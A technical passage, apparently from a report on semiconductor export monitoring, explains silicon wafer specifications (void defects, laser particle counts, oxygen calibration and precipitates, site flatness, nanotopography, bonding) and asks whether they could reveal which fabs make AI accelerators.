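The most direct remedy is to grow a crystal without voids by keeping v/G close to the critical value across the whole radius and length of the crystal. This is difficult because the surface cools faster than the centre. Wafer makers redesign the hot zone, the arrangement of heaters and heat shields around the crystal, to make the gradient more even. Kim expected this method to be slow and to waste more crystal. But Furuya and colleagues reported that Mitsubishi was making more than 100,000 such wafers a month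 in 2001, in diameters up to 300mm, at a lower cost than annealed or epitaxial wafers. They were describing their own company's product, but wafers of this type did become common. MEMC also sold a cheaper compromise, a crystal that had a small core with a few voids and no clusters outside it.

A wafer maker that plans to anneal its wafers can take the opposite approach to crystal growth and pull the crystal three or four times faster than usual. This leaves the crystal rich in vacancies, but it passes quickly through the temperatures at which voids grow, so the voids are numerous but small. Adding a little nitrogen makes them smaller still. The maker then heats the polished wafers in argon or hydrogen to around 1200°C, typically for an hour or more. Oxygen escapes from the surface, the oxide lining of the nearby voids dissolves, and silicon atoms fill the holes. Voids deeper in the wafer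 remain but do little harm. The furnace can also contaminate the wafers. Furuya and colleagues report iron contamination a hundred times higher at the edges of hydrogen-annealed wafers than on polished ones.

An epitaxial layer covers the pits. Huff states that a layer thicker than about 100nm is enough, and layers for processors at that time were 2–4 micrometres thick. Epitaxy can also create defects, such as stacking faults.

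The remedies for crystal defects are substitutes, so buyers choose among them based on price and the wafer's other requirements. A memory maker might order annealed wafers one year and defect-free crystal the next without changing its products.

### Counting surface defects with a laser

To count defects, a wafer maker spins the wafer under a narrow laser beam. A clean polished surface reflects the beam in one direction, while a particle, pit or scratch scatters some of the light sideways into detectors. The maker counts each point that scatters light as a localized light scatterer (LLS).

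Small objects are very hard to see this way. For an object of diameter d much smaller than the light's wavelength λ, the scattered light is proportional to

d⁶/λ⁴

Halving the diameter reduces the signal by a factor of 64. Below a certain size, the signal can't be distinguished from haze, the faint scattering from the surface's roughness. Scanner makers have moved to ultraviolet lasers, whose shorter wavelength increases the signal, but a detection limit remains. Every LLS count therefore has a size threshold. For example, an order might allow up to 30 defects of 45nm or larger and not count smaller ones.

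The reported size is also an estimate, based on the light a defect scatters. Operators calibrate the scanner by depositing spheres of known diameter on a clean wafer, a procedure that SEMI has standardized as M53. A "45nm" defect is one that scatters as much light as a 45nm reference sphere. A metal particle of that apparent size may be smaller, and a shallow pit may be wider.

SEMI's *Silicon Wafer NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2024) list the companion guide, M52, as covering the 130nm to 5nm generations. M52 is about the scanners' performance and does not set the number of defects a fab accepts on its wafers.

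Comparing two orders with different size thresholds requires an assumption about how many small defects there are for each large one. The industry usually assumes that the number of defects above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. Ten defects of 65nm or larger would then correspond to 10 × (65/26)², or about 63, of 26nm or larger. ITRS reported that many fabs derived their particle limits this way because 65nm was the size they could measure reliably.

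The assumption works poorly for pits. Furuya and colleagues found that 10,000 conventional wafers averaged 111 defects larger than 106nm each. The square law would predict about 300 defects larger than 65nm, but their example wafer had about 2,000. The two counts came from different instruments, and one wafer may not be typical. But a gap this large would make sense if most pits were only slightly bigger than 65nm, since voids from the same crystal tend to have similar sizes. The square law could therefore badly mislead an inspector comparing a pitted wafer with a pit-free one.

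Engineers have also long disagreed about the threshold chips need. The roadmap set it at half the size of the smallest critical feature. In the user comments that Huff and colleagues collected for the 2005 roadmap, one respondent called this "folly", and another argued from actual customer specifications that a threshold as large as the technology generation was ample. Wafer-cleaning specialists insisted that chip makers needed the smaller size.

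IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), a chapter of the roadmap that succeeded ITRS, still uses the half-size rule. For the most sensitive features, it puts the size of a killing particle at 3nm, which is too small for any production instrument to count. The chapter covers the water and chemicals that touch the wafer during processing, where the counters in use detect particles of about 20nm with limited efficiency. It recommends controlling what fabs can measure upstream, such as filter quality, and estimating the number of smaller particles from those measurements. Scanners for bare wafers can detect smaller particles than the counters for water can, but their limit is also well above 3nm. The threshold in a leading-edge wafer order therefore reflects what the best scanners can detect as much as what the chips require.

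The particle size threshold probably distinguishes process generations better than anything else in this part of the specification. A maker of 90nm power regulators has no reason to pay for a wafer scanned for particles down to 20 or 30nm. Makers of DRAM and advanced logic both do, so a fine threshold suggests an advanced fab but doesn't show whether it makes memory or logic.

### The yield model and large dies

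In the Poisson model described earlier, a large die needs a cleaner wafer than a small one. The earlier version treated every defect as fatal, while the full form includes R, the fraction of defects that actually kill a die:

Y = exp(−D × A × R)

As before, D is the density of defects and A the area of the die.

Setting Y to 0.99 again gives DAR = 0.01005, so the number of defects allowed on a 300mm wafer, with its area of 707cm², is

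N = 707 × D = 7.1 / (A × R)

If every defect kills a die (R = 1), this gives the limits calculated earlier, about 7 defects for 1 cm² dies and 0.9 for 8 cm² accelerator dies.

Other choices in the calculation change the limit as much as the eightfold difference does, so that difference does not clearly define a special grade for accelerators. If only one defect in five is fatal, because the others land on harmless parts of the chip or are too small to matter, the limits rise to about 36 and 4.4. Huff and colleagues listed the right value of R among the open problems of the roadmap. The 1% allowance is also a convention. The cleaning specialists at ITRS changed it to 0.1% for particles just before gate formation because the resulting limit, ten times tighter, agreed better with the specifications for cleaning equipment. Since fabs clean wafers before the critical steps, ITRS let incoming wafers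 have twice as many particles as the model allowed. Some of the specialists objected that this sent the wrong message to equipment makers.

Accelerator designers also reduce R by including spare processing blocks. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical blocks, but the product uses at most 132, so Nvidia can usually disable a defective block instead of discarding the whole die. DRAM designers similarly include spare rows and columns of memory cells. An 8cm² accelerator die with many repeated blocks can therefore tolerate more defects than a die of the same size without redundancy.

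### Why accelerators do not have their own grade

A fab generally specifies wafers for a manufacturing process, and every product made with that process starts on the same wafers. A contract manufacturer's 5nm line, for example, may make both phone processors and AI accelerators. Its engineers qualify each supplier's wafer by running it through the whole process, which takes months, and they would have to repeat this work for a second grade of wafer.

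The savings from a second grade would be small. A blank 300mm wafer costs something like a hundred dollars, while a finished leading-edge wafer sells for well over ten thousand. Suppose a fab bought wafers at the looser limit, 0.01 killing defects per square centimetre, to save money on its small chips. Phone processors of 1cm² would lose the planned 1%, but accelerator dies would lose

1 − exp(−0.01 × 8) ≈ 8%

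On a wafer with 65 accelerator dies, this is about five dies, which are worth far more than the blank wafer. A fab that makes both products is better off buying clean wafers for everything. Server processors, graphics chips and large network switches also have big dies, so a fab that makes no accelerators may set the same limit.

Conversely, a plant that makes only accelerators might order cleaner wafers than any other 5nm plant. This would be hard to notice, because the wafer contributes so few of the defects. A mature leading-edge process typically has around 0.1 killing defects per square centimetre in total, and the strict limit for an 8cm² die, 0.00126 per square centimetre, is about 1% of that. A manager who wanted more working accelerators would look first at the many hundreds of process steps, where most of the defects arise.

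### How oxygen gets into the crystal

Each purchase order also specifies the amount of oxygen dissolved in the wafer. Oxygen dissolves out of the quartz crucible into the molten silicon, and most of it escapes from the surface as silicon monoxide gas. Currents in the melt carry a small part of the rest to the growing crystal, where each oxygen atom settles between two silicon atoms. Engineers call this interstitial oxygen.

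Currents in the silicon melt become turbulent in the large crucibles needed for large crystals, which makes the oxygen content hard to control. The melt conducts electricity, so a magnetic field slows its movement. Kim describes a method in which two magnets with opposing vertical fields surround the crucible. For 200mm crystals, this kept the oxygen within 2 parts per million of the target, with 5% variation or less from centre to edge. Kim expected that 300mm crystals would not grow as single crystals without the magnets.

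Kim gives the range for 200mm wafers in 2000 as 19–31 parts per million atomic (ppma), meaning oxygen atoms per million silicon atoms. The figure comes with a label, "ASTM 1979", without which it has little meaning. Laboratories measure oxygen by shining infrared light through the wafer. Oxygen bonded to silicon absorbs light at a wavelength of about 9 micrometres, and the laboratory multiplies the strength of the absorption by a calibration factor to get the number of atoms. Standards bodies have changed this factor several times. For the same wafer, with an absorption coefficient of 3 per centimetre, three calibrations give:

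| Calibration | Factor (atoms per cm²) | Oxygen reported |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM 1979 | 4.81 × 10¹⁷ | 28.9ppma |
| ASTM 1983 | 2.45 × 10¹⁷ | 14.7ppma |
| International, 1988 | 3.14 × 10¹⁷ | 18.8ppma |

Kim's range of 19–31ppma, which uses the 1979 calibration factor, becomes about 10–16ppma with the 1983 factor and 12–20ppma with the 1988 one. All three factors remain in use to some extent, partly because fabs dislike rewriting specifications that work. A wafer specified at "15ppma" is near the maximum of Kim's range by the 1983 factor but below its minimum by the 1979 factor. A monitor who collected oxygen values from several suppliers without recording the calibration could easily mistake one type of customer for two.

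The infrared method also fails for heavily doped silicon, which absorbs too much of the light. Many epitaxial wafers for logic have been grown on heavily doped substrates. Laboratories measure the oxygen in these substrates with other techniques, some of which destroy the sample.

### What oxygen does in a wafer

Oxygen makes wafers stronger. When a hot wafer is under stress, rows of atoms can slip past each other and leave dislocations. Oxygen atoms gather along the dislocations and hold them in place, so an ordinary wafer survives furnace steps that would warp a crystal without oxygen.

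The crystal contains more oxygen than it can hold in solution at the temperatures of most factory steps. Over time, the excess precipitates as small particles of silicon oxide, called bulk microdefects (BMDs). These usually start to form between about 600°C and 800°C and grow at about 1000°C. A standard test heats a wafer to 800°C for 4 hours and 1000°C for 16 hours. A technician then splits the wafer, etches the broken face and counts the precipitates under a microscope. Silicon oxide takes up about twice as much space as the silicon it replaces, so precipitation is faster in vacancy-rich silicon, where the vacancies provide the extra room.

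The precipitates are useful because they trap metals. Tiny amounts of iron, copper or nickel get onto wafers from equipment and chemicals and move quickly through hot silicon. If they end up in a transistor or a memory cell, they cause current to leak. As the wafer cools, the metals come out of solution and collect at the precipitates, deep in the wafer and away from the circuits, a process called intrinsic gettering. Furuya and colleagues tested it by contaminating wafers with iron and putting them through simulated chip processing. Wafers that had received an additional low-temperature heat treatment ended with about a tenth as much dissolved iron as wafers without it.

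Precipitates among the transistors would cause leakage, so the top of the wafer has to be free of them. Fabs traditionally created this clean zone with a long, hot furnace step at the start of processing, which let oxygen near the surface escape. In four hours at 1150°C, oxygen atoms typically move 14 micrometres or more, which is far enough to create the zone. Epitaxial wafers start with a clean zone because the gas that forms their top layer adds almost no oxygen.

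Too much precipitation is also harmful. It uses up the dissolved oxygen that strengthens the wafer, and large precipitates can create new dislocations, so the wafer warps more easily. Kim warned that excess vacancies in fast-pulled crystals could cause abnormal precipitation and shorten the time that DRAM cells hold their charge. Buyers therefore want both a lower and an upper limit.

### Separating precipitates from oxygen content

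For a long time, a fab could get the precipitate density it wanted by specifying the wafer's oxygen content, because it knew its furnace steps and could choose the oxygen to suit them. Two developments weakened this connection between oxygen content and precipitate density.

Wafer makers learned to control the precipitates directly. MEMC sold a heat treatment called Magic Denuded Zone, which produced a deep clean zone and a suitable density of precipitates without the fab's usual furnace steps. In such treatments, the supplier heats the wafer very briefly to around 1200°C or above and cools it quickly. The heat creates new vacancies. Those near the surface escape, and precipitates form only in the middle, where vacancies remain. Huff writes that the resulting gettering is independent of the oxygen content and depends essentially on the local vacancy concentration. ITRS confirmed in 2011 that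 advanced manufacturing could control gettering and oxygen content separately.

Meanwhile, fabs gave up most of their long furnace steps because prolonged heating spreads the dopants too far in small transistors. ITRS noted that the cooler, shorter heat cycles were not suitable for producing many precipitates, and advised customers who relied on gettering to discuss the options with their supplier. A modern logic process has no step that could create a deep clean zone. Oxygen atoms move less than 0.2 micrometres in a rapid ten-second step at 1050°C, compared with 14 micrometres in the old furnace step.

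The problem is worse for crystals grown without voids, which have almost no surplus vacancies and, in some rings of the wafer, a slight surplus of interstitials. Furuya and colleagues found far fewer precipitates in those rings after the standard test. Heating the wafers first to 665°C for three and a half hours increased the number there by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A buyer of defect-free crystal who wants gettering therefore has to order an additional treatment.

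There is little public evidence about precipitates in wafers from the 2020s. The physics of the cooler cycles has not changed since 2011, and newer transistors tolerate even less time at high temperature, so precipitates in advanced logic wafers must come mainly from the supplier's treatment. Some buyers clearly still want them, because industry groups rarely write a new measuring guide for a property that nobody specifies, and SEMI's 2024 minutes list a draft guide for using a laser to measure the density of precipitates and the width of the clean zone in annealed wafers. But the minutes do not identify the customers, who could be making memory, image sensors or older chips.

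Memory makers thin the DRAM dies in an accelerator's HBM stacks to roughly 50 micrometres or less, which removes more than 90% of the original wafer, along with its precipitates and much of the metal they have trapped. They can protect the thinned die by leaving a finely damaged layer on its back that also traps metals. The precipitates still matter during the hundreds of steps before thinning, so HBM makers have no obvious reason to order different wafers from those used for other DRAM.

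### Oxygen values for different chips

The old roadmaps used one oxygen range for advanced chips of all types. Huff gives it as about 18–31ppma, with a tolerance of 2ppma, and Kim gives the same range for the 300mm wafers of 2000–2005. Both used, or appear to have used, the 1979 conversion factor, so the range is about 12–20ppma on the 1988 scale. Advanced logic, DRAM and NAND flash all fit within it. Individual buyers choose narrower ranges, and current values are usually confidential.

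Makers of different types of chip have reasons to favour different oxygen contents. DRAM cells are very sensitive to leakage, so DRAM makers have traditionally wanted strong gettering, and therefore plenty of oxygen or a special heat treatment. NAND makers need strong wafers because they stack hundreds of layers, which strain the wafer. Logic makers can rely partly on the substrate under the epitaxial layer for gettering, since silicon heavily doped with boron also traps iron. These preferences overlap, and a supplier's heat treatment can substitute for a higher oxygen content, so two DRAM makers may well differ more from each other than either does from a logic maker.

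Power devices are the exception because in many high-voltage switches the current flows through the full thickness of the wafer, so precipitates anywhere in it can cause leakage. Oxygen can also form clusters at around 450°C that release electrons and change the resistivity, which is a serious problem in the lightly doped silicon these devices need. Partly for this reason, their makers often buy float-zone wafers, which have roughly a hundredth of the usual oxygen or less. Float-zone crystals are generally no wider than 200mm, so for power devices made on 300mm wafers, suppliers grow low-oxygen crystals in strong magnetic fields.

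An unusually low oxygen content is therefore good evidence that a 300mm order is for power or radio chips, and an inspector could give it low priority. This helps somewhat, because diameter alone no longer rules out makers of power chips. An oxygen value in the normal range would barely change the inspector's estimate, because plants making HBM or accelerator logic buy from the same range as plants making phone memory, laptop processors and storage chips. A covert buyer could also pick any value in the middle of that range and add a supplier's heat treatment if the process needed more precipitates.

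## Site flatness and nanotopography

Flatness might distinguish advanced chip makers better than oxygen content, which barely distinguishes them. The flatness a fab needs depends on its scanner, which prints a usable pattern only within a thin range of surface heights called the depth of focus. For the finest patterns, this range is about 100nm or less. A 300mm wafer is 775,000nm thick, so a thickness error of one part in ten thousand would use up most of the range. Higher-resolution scanners usually have a smaller depth of focus, so the flatness a fab orders could be a clue to which scanner it owns.

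### Thickness variation and the best-fit plane

The simplest measure of flatness is total thickness variation, the difference between the thickest and thinnest points on the wafer. It is a poor guide to focus because the scanner measures the surface height and then raises, lowers and tilts the wafer to match the image plane. Only the shape that remains after these corrections uses up depth of focus. For example, a perfectly wedge-shaped 300mm wafer that is 300nm thicker at one edge than at the opposite edge has a total thickness variation of 300nm, but it slopes by only 1nm per millimetre, or 26nm across the width of an exposure field. The scanner corrects this slope by tilting the wafer, so the wedge causes no focus error.

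SFQR measures that remaining shape. The letters stand for site, front surface, least squares and range. The supplier divides the wafer into rectangular sites and works from a map of the wafer's thickness. As SEMI's *Test Method for Determining Wafer-Near-Edge Geometry Using Partial Wafer Site Flatness* explains, the thickness map represents the front surface when a clean, perfectly flat chuck pulls the back of the wafer flat. For each site, software fits the plane

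z = a + bx + cy

that minimizes the sum of the squared height differences. SFQR is the distance from the highest point above this plane to the lowest point below it.

The table illustrates the calculation with nine heights on a square grid. Each height is in nanometres, with its distance from the best-fit plane in brackets.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 72 (−8) | 114 (+4) | 132 (−8) |
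| Centre | 74 (+4) | 116 (+16) | 134 (+4) |
| Bottom | 52 (−8) | 94 (+4) | 112 (−8) |

The average height is 100nm. The plane rises 30nm per step to the right and 10nm per step towards the top, so its height at the top right corner is 100 + 30 + 10 = 140nm. The surface there is at 132nm, 8nm below the plane. The raw heights span 82nm, but after the scanner corrects height and tilt, only a shallow dome remains, with an SFQR of 16 − (−8) = 24nm. Real maps have thousands of points in each site, but the method is the same.

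### What a flatness limit leaves out

An SFQR value means little without the site size. Scanners adjust height and tilt as the exposure slit moves, so suppliers often use sites of 26mm by 8mm, roughly the size of the slit, whereas older practice used 25mm squares. On a smoothly curved surface, the height difference grows with the square of the distance. A wafer that curves by 49nm over 25mm in the scanning direction curves by only 5nm over 8mm, so its SFQR could be 49nm or 5nm depending on the site. In 2005, Huff and colleagues still considered the 25mm square relevant and noted that the industry had neither standardized nor widely adopted a measure designed for scanning.

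A limit also needs a rule for how many sites must meet it. ITRS points out that site flatness can't fall below zero and usually follows a lognormal distribution, with a long tail of bad sites. Suppose a wafer has 300 sites with a median SFQR of 20nm, and the logarithms of the values have a standard deviation of 0.26. If the sites vary independently, about five of them will exceed 35nm, while only about one wafer in sixteen will have any site above 50nm. One buyer might order "35nm on 98% of sites" and another "50nm on all sites", and most of these wafers would meet both specifications. A monitor who recorded only 35nm and 50nm would think the first buyer needed much flatter wafers.

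SFQR assumes a perfect chuck, but Huff and colleagues reported that fabs used so many different chucks that suppliers could not realistically measure every wafer as its customer would hold it. A particle trapped between the wafer and the chuck pushes up the front surface. ITRS reported general agreement that particles larger than 50 micrometres on the back would affect focus. In an earlier survey, however, chip makers did not report that particles on the back were noticeably worsening site flatness.

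### The edge of the wafer

Polishing pads press harder on the wafer's rim and wear it away faster, so the surface curves downwards over the last few millimetres. Engineers call this edge roll-off. Many sites near the rim are incomplete because the sites are rectangular and the wafer is round.

ESFQR applies the SFQR calculation to a ring near the wafer's edge. The supplier divides the ring into sectors, commonly 72 of 5° each, and finds the range of deviations from the best-fit plane in each one. SEMI's *Test Method for Determining Wafer Near Edge Geometry* recommends this approach because it treats the whole edge consistently. Other measures use incomplete rectangular sites, the total drop at the rim, or the surface's curvature along a radius.

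These methods are still changing. ITRS noted in 2011 that the industry had agreed on how to measure the edge but not on the values that future generations would need. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Japan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2026) record that proposals on the ESFQR and curvature standards failed committee review, so the task force is preparing revisions.

The formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer suggests that a maker of phone processors has almost as much to gain from a flat edge as a maker of accelerators, even though a large die is lost if only one corner is out of focus. A 300mm wafer holds about 65 dies of 800mm², of which about 55 would also fit within a 280mm circle. About 15% of these large dies therefore extend into the outer 10mm, compared with about 14% of 100mm² dies.

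Some tighter edge requirements become standard for everyone. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Europe TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2024) reports that members voted to tighten the diameter tolerance for 300mm wafers from ±0.2mm to ±0.1mm. An ASML representative helped prepare the proposal. Every supplier that follows the standard will meet the new tolerance, including those selling to makers of power chips.

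### Calculating the depth of focus

Imagine two light rays that meet at a point in the image, one coming straight down and the other at the steepest angle the lens allows, θ. If the surface is a distance z above or below that point, the lengths of the two optical paths differ by nz(1 − cos θ), where n is the refractive index of the medium above the wafer. By convention, the image is still usable until the difference reaches a quarter of a wavelength. The surface can therefore be up to λ/[4n(1 − cos θ)] too high or too low. The total range is twice this distance, and since sin θ = NA/n,

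DOF = λ / [2n(1 − √(1 − (NA/n)²))]

Engineers multiply the result by a process factor, which depends on the pattern, the illumination and the resist. The table uses a factor of 1.

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Depth of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 248nm | 0.80 | 310nm |
| Dry | 193nm | 0.93 | 153nm |
| Immersion | 193nm | 1.35 | 103nm |
| EUV | 13.5nm | 0.33 | 120nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5nm | 0.55 | 41nm |

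For immersion, n is 1.44, so NA/n = 0.9375 and the square root is 0.348. The formula gives 193 / (2 × 1.44 × 0.652) = 103nm. Textbooks often use the approximation nλ/NA², which is accurate for small angles. For EUV at an NA of 0.33 it gives 124nm, close to the full result, but for immersion it gives 153nm, about 50% too high.

EUV scanners with an NA of 0.33 print lines about a third as wide as immersion scanners can in one exposure, yet have a slightly greater depth of focus. The shorter wavelength improves resolution, and the much narrower cone of light keeps the image in focus over a longer distance. The first EUV fabs therefore did not need much flatter wafers for lithography than immersion fabs did. ITRS had already written in 2011 that its flatness targets might be sufficient or even stricter than necessary if chip makers adopted EUV, depending on the NA.

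Scanners with an NA of 0.55 need flatter wafers because their depth of focus is only about a third of that of the first EUV scanners. Intel was the first company to install one, and SK Hynix, a memory maker, has also bought one. These scanners expose a field of 26mm by 16.5mm (429mm²), half the usual size. To make an 800mm² accelerator die with one, a fab would have to join two exposures, or the designer would have to split the die into smaller ones. The first large orders for wafers this flat may well come from makers of laptop processors or memory.

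The process factor can change the comparison noticeably. Illumination tuned for dense parallel lines often extends their depth of focus, while isolated lines and small holes have less. The raised absorbing layer on an EUV mask also shifts the best focus by different amounts for different patterns. The calculated values are best read as a ranking of scanners, with approximate differences between them.

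### How much of the focus the wafer uses

Wafer unevenness is only one of the errors that must fit within the depth of focus. The scanner positions the wafer imperfectly, its lens or mirrors have small aberrations, and the chuck is not quite flat. Layers the fab has already built leave the surface uneven, and the resist has its own thickness. The mask adds only a little error, because optics that shrink a pattern four times shrink height errors on the mask sixteen times.

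If these errors are independent, their combined size is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. Take invented values of 50nm for relief from earlier layers, 35nm for the scanner, 30nm for the wafer's site flatness, 15nm for the chuck and 10nm for the mask. The total is

√(50² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10²) ≈ 70nm

Halving the wafer's contribution to 15nm lowers the total only to 65nm, and a perfectly flat wafer would lower it to 64nm. A fab with this budget would gain more from smoothing the layers it deposits than from buying flatter wafers. Both immersion scanners and the first EUV scanners could tolerate the 70nm total, but a high-NA scanner could not.

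The share of the focus budget used by a wafer with an SFQR of 30nm depends on the scanner. The table shows this share as a simple fraction of the depth of focus and as a fraction of the squared budget, which is the fairer measure if the errors are independent.

| Scanner | Depth of focus | Simple share | Share of squared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 103nm | 29% | 8% |
| EUV, NA 0.33 | 120nm | 25% | 6% |
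| EUV, NA 0.55 | 41nm | 73% | 54% |

With high-NA scanners, site flatness turns from a minor item in the budget into the largest one, unless wafer makers improve it.

### Making flatter wafers

The biggest improvement in flatness so far came with the move to 300mm wafers, which brought double-side polishing. In single-side polishing, a plate holds the wafer's back while a pad polishes the front, so unevenness in either the back or the plate affects the finished surface. In double-side polishing, the wafer moves freely between two pads, which make its faces nearly parallel. ITRS projected that small refinements of this method would satisfy chip makers down to about the 20nm generation, and that new techniques might be needed after that.

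One candidate method was to correct each wafer individually. *Manufacture of Extremely Flat 300 mm Silicon Wafers* (Tricard, Dumas and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this with magnetorheological finishing, in which a magnetic field stiffens a fluid containing iron particles so that it polishes a small spot. The machine polishes for longer where the wafer is too thick. The US standards institute NIST supplied an infrared instrument that measured total thickness variation with a reproducibility of 3 nm. NIST catalogued the paper in 2021, but the work is clearly older, because the abstract refers to 2010 as a future date.

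Such instruments also let a supplier sort wafers after polishing. ITRS describes a cost model for deciding whether to inspect every wafer for site flatness. The model compares the supplier's extra cost with the value of the chips that bad sites would ruin. A supplier that inspects every wafer can send the flattest ones to demanding customers, but if it has plenty of them, it can also send them to a customer with a loose limit. Measurements of the wafers in a fab's storeroom could therefore suggest a more demanding process than the one the fab runs.

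### Bumps a few millimetres wide

Nanotopography is height variation of nanometres over distances of millimetres. *Nanotopography metrology for leading edge 300-mm process integration* (Valley, Templeton and colleagues, 2002) quotes SEMI's M43 standard, which defines it as deviations of the front surface from a plane, with spatial wavelengths of approximately 0.2 to 20 mm. The definition covers the fixed quality area, which is the wafer's surface minus a narrow band at the rim. SEMI's M78, *Guide for Determining Nanotopography of Unpatterned Silicon Wafers High Volume Manufacturing*, gives heights from a few nanometres to several hundred for typical dips, bumps and waves.

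To measure nanotopography, an instrument maps the front surface with light. Software filters out slow changes in height, such as the bow of the whole wafer, then moves a small window over the map and records the difference between the highest and lowest points inside it. Windows of 2 mm and 10 mm are common. Two nanotopography figures are comparable only if they were measured with the same settings. M78 includes a decision tree for choosing the settings and requires the supplier to state which ones it used.

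A wafer whose faces ripple in parallel can have a good SFQR but poor nanotopography. SFQR depends on thickness, which is uniform in such a wafer. A bump on the back worsens SFQR because the chuck pushes it through to the front. Nanotopography depends on the front surface while the wafer is free of the chuck. The chuck can flatten long ripples, but silicon 0.775 mm thick is too stiff to flatten completely when the ripples are only a few millimetres long. The remaining ripples use up some of the depth of focus, as Valley and colleagues emphasized.

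The greater problem is usually polishing. Near the start of production, the fab insulates neighbouring transistors from each other with oxide-filled trenches. It covers the silicon with silicon nitride, etches trenches through the nitride into the silicon, and fills them with oxide. Chemical-mechanical polishing, which combines a reactive liquid with a rotating pad, then removes the excess oxide down to the nitride. The pad can bend to follow a wave 100mm long and remove the oxide evenly, but it is too stiff to follow a dip a few millimetres wide, so it presses harder on the higher surface around the dip.

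If a hump stands 20nm above a nearby dip and the pad follows three quarters of that height difference, the film on the hump ends up 5nm thinner than the film in the dip. If the fab stops polishing early, oxide remains on the nitride in the dip and blocks the next step, which strips the nitride. If the fab continues until the dip is clear, the nitride on the hump wears thin. In processes with fin-shaped transistors, the fab then etches the oxide down by a fixed depth to expose the fins, so the fins stand 5nm taller where the oxide started 5nm lower. For a fin about 50nm high, this adds 10% to the height and about 10% to the current. Modern polishing liquids attack nitride much more slowly than oxide, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

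Valley and colleagues reported in 2002 that several manufacturers of advanced chips had begun to specify nanotopography, and that all of them made complex, fast chips with large dies. That description would also fit an accelerator maker. Three years later, Huff and colleagues found that chip makers were either very interested in nanotopography or not interested at all. For a short time, then, one could infer a lot about a buyer from whether its order included a nanotopography limit.

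The limit has since become much more common. By 2011, the ITRS ranked nanotopography and site flatness as the most critical aspects of a wafer's surface shape, in requirements covering both DRAM and high-performance logic. M78 was written for high-volume production from the 130nm to the 22nm generation, a range that includes many fabs now making legacy chips. An accelerator maker still needs good nanotopography, but so does almost anyone who polishes trenches on a 300mm wafer with small transistors.

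### Bonding two wafers together

NAND makers rely less on the finest lithography, so they had less reason to pay for extreme flatness until wafer bonding arrived. China's YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two face to face. Japan's Kioxia has adopted a similar method. Each surface consists of oxide with small copper pads, which must meet the pads on the other wafer.

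When two clean, smooth surfaces touch, attraction between them pulls the wafers together and bends them to close small gaps. A common estimate is that a gap of radius R closes if its height h satisfies

h < R² × √(3γ / (2E′t³))

where γ is the surface energy of the bond, E′ is the stiffness of silicon and t is the thickness of each wafer. With γ at 0.1 joules per square metre, a plausible value before heating, a gap 20mm wide closes if it is less than about 4 micrometres high. A gap 4mm wide closes only if it is less than about 180nm high. The permitted height falls with the square of the width, so bonding is far more sensitive to nanotopography than to gentle bow. Most wafers with nanotopography of a few tens of nanometres should still bond.

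Bending also moves the pattern sideways, by about half the wafer's thickness multiplied by the slope, because one side of the wafer stretches and the other shrinks. If a wafer bends to follow a wave that is 50nm from peak to valley and 10mm long, points on its surface move by up to 6nm. This hardly matters for copper pads hundreds of nanometres wide.

Nanotopography matters much more for backside power delivery, which puts the wires that supply current on the back of the wafer and leaves the front for signals. The fab builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds that side to a carrier wafer, and removes almost all of the original silicon from the back. It then has to print contacts on the back that line up with the transistors, and errors of a few nanometres matter. The scanner can correct smooth distortions across a field, but it can't easily correct distortions that change every few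 millimetres. Intel uses backside power in its 18A process, and TSMC has announced it for its A16 process.

Total thickness variation matters little for focus, but it does affect silicon removal. If a fab grinds parallel to the back of the carrier to leave 500nm of silicon, and the carrier's thickness varies by 300nm, the remaining silicon would also vary by 300nm, from 350nm to 650nm. Fabs avoid this by building a layer into the wafer that stops the etching at a set depth, but a uniform carrier still makes the work easier. Edge roll-off also causes problems, because the outermost ring does not bond and can break off during thinning. Fabs often cut away the rim of the upper wafer first and lose some usable area.

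Bonding thus gives makers of flash memory and leading-edge logic similar reasons to order flat wafers with good edges. DRAM makers are also developing bonded designs, and HBM makers are working on joining dies with copper pads instead of solder bumps. A buyer that suddenly requires much flatter wafers could be adding backside power to its processors or starting to make a new generation of storage chips.

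### Two groups of buyers in 2005

Huff and colleagues surveyed chip makers for the 2005 roadmap and found two clusters in the SFQR they ordered. One group ordered wafers with an SFQR about equal to the technology generation, or about 90nm for a 90nm process. The other accepted values about 40% larger.

A 40% difference is almost exactly one generation, because each generation name was about 0.7 times the one before it, and 1.4 × 0.7 ≈ 1. A relaxed buyer at the 65nm generation would order wafers with an SFQR limit of 65 × 1.4 = 91nm, practically the same as a strict buyer at 90nm. Even when flatness followed the process quite closely, a monitor who knew only the SFQR limit could at best narrow the buyer down to two neighbouring generations.

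The survey was probably small, and Huff and colleagues did not name the buyers in either group. The split may have been between logic and memory makers, between fabs with newer and older chucks, or between companies that polished their layers well and those that relied on the wafer. The explanation matters for monitoring because the property would help to separate logic from memory if the strict buyers were mostly logic makers, but there is no evidence that they were.

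The roadmap used the strict rule. Tricard and colleagues cite its 2005 forecasts of site flatness below 50nm by 2010 and possibly 25nm by 2015, and its half-pitches for those years were 45nm and 25nm. The rule could not have continued for long after 2015. Applied to process names, which are marketing labels, it would require an SFQR of 5nm at the 5nm generation, a twentieth of what an EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 can tolerate.

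### Values for current processes

No public standard gives SFQR values for 7nm or 3nm wafers. In November 2024, SEMI's committee reported a long discussion about whether to give the 11nm to 3nm generations the same reference values in M49 as 16nm. These values describe the wafers used to test measuring instruments and are not purchasing limits, but the proposal to reuse the 16nm values suggests that some members saw little need for tighter instruments below 16nm. By February 2025, the task force had agreed to publish no values for the smaller generations, according to SEMI minutes.

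The committee did keep a way to estimate them. In June 2025, SEMI members compared two methods for an explanatory section of M49. One used the scanner's resolution, wavelength and NA, and several constants. The other also used process generations, the resolutions that ASML and Nikon advertise, and multiple patterning. The methods gave similar SFQR values.

The depths of focus above allow a rough version of this calculation. Under the old rule, a 28nm process would need an SFQR of about 28nm, which is 27% of an immersion scanner's depth of focus. The table applies the same 27% to other processes.

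| Process | Scanner for the finest layers | Estimated SFQR |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm logic | Immersion | 28nm |
| 7nm logic without EUV | Immersion | 28nm |
| 5nm and 3nm logic | EUV, NA 0.33 | 33nm |
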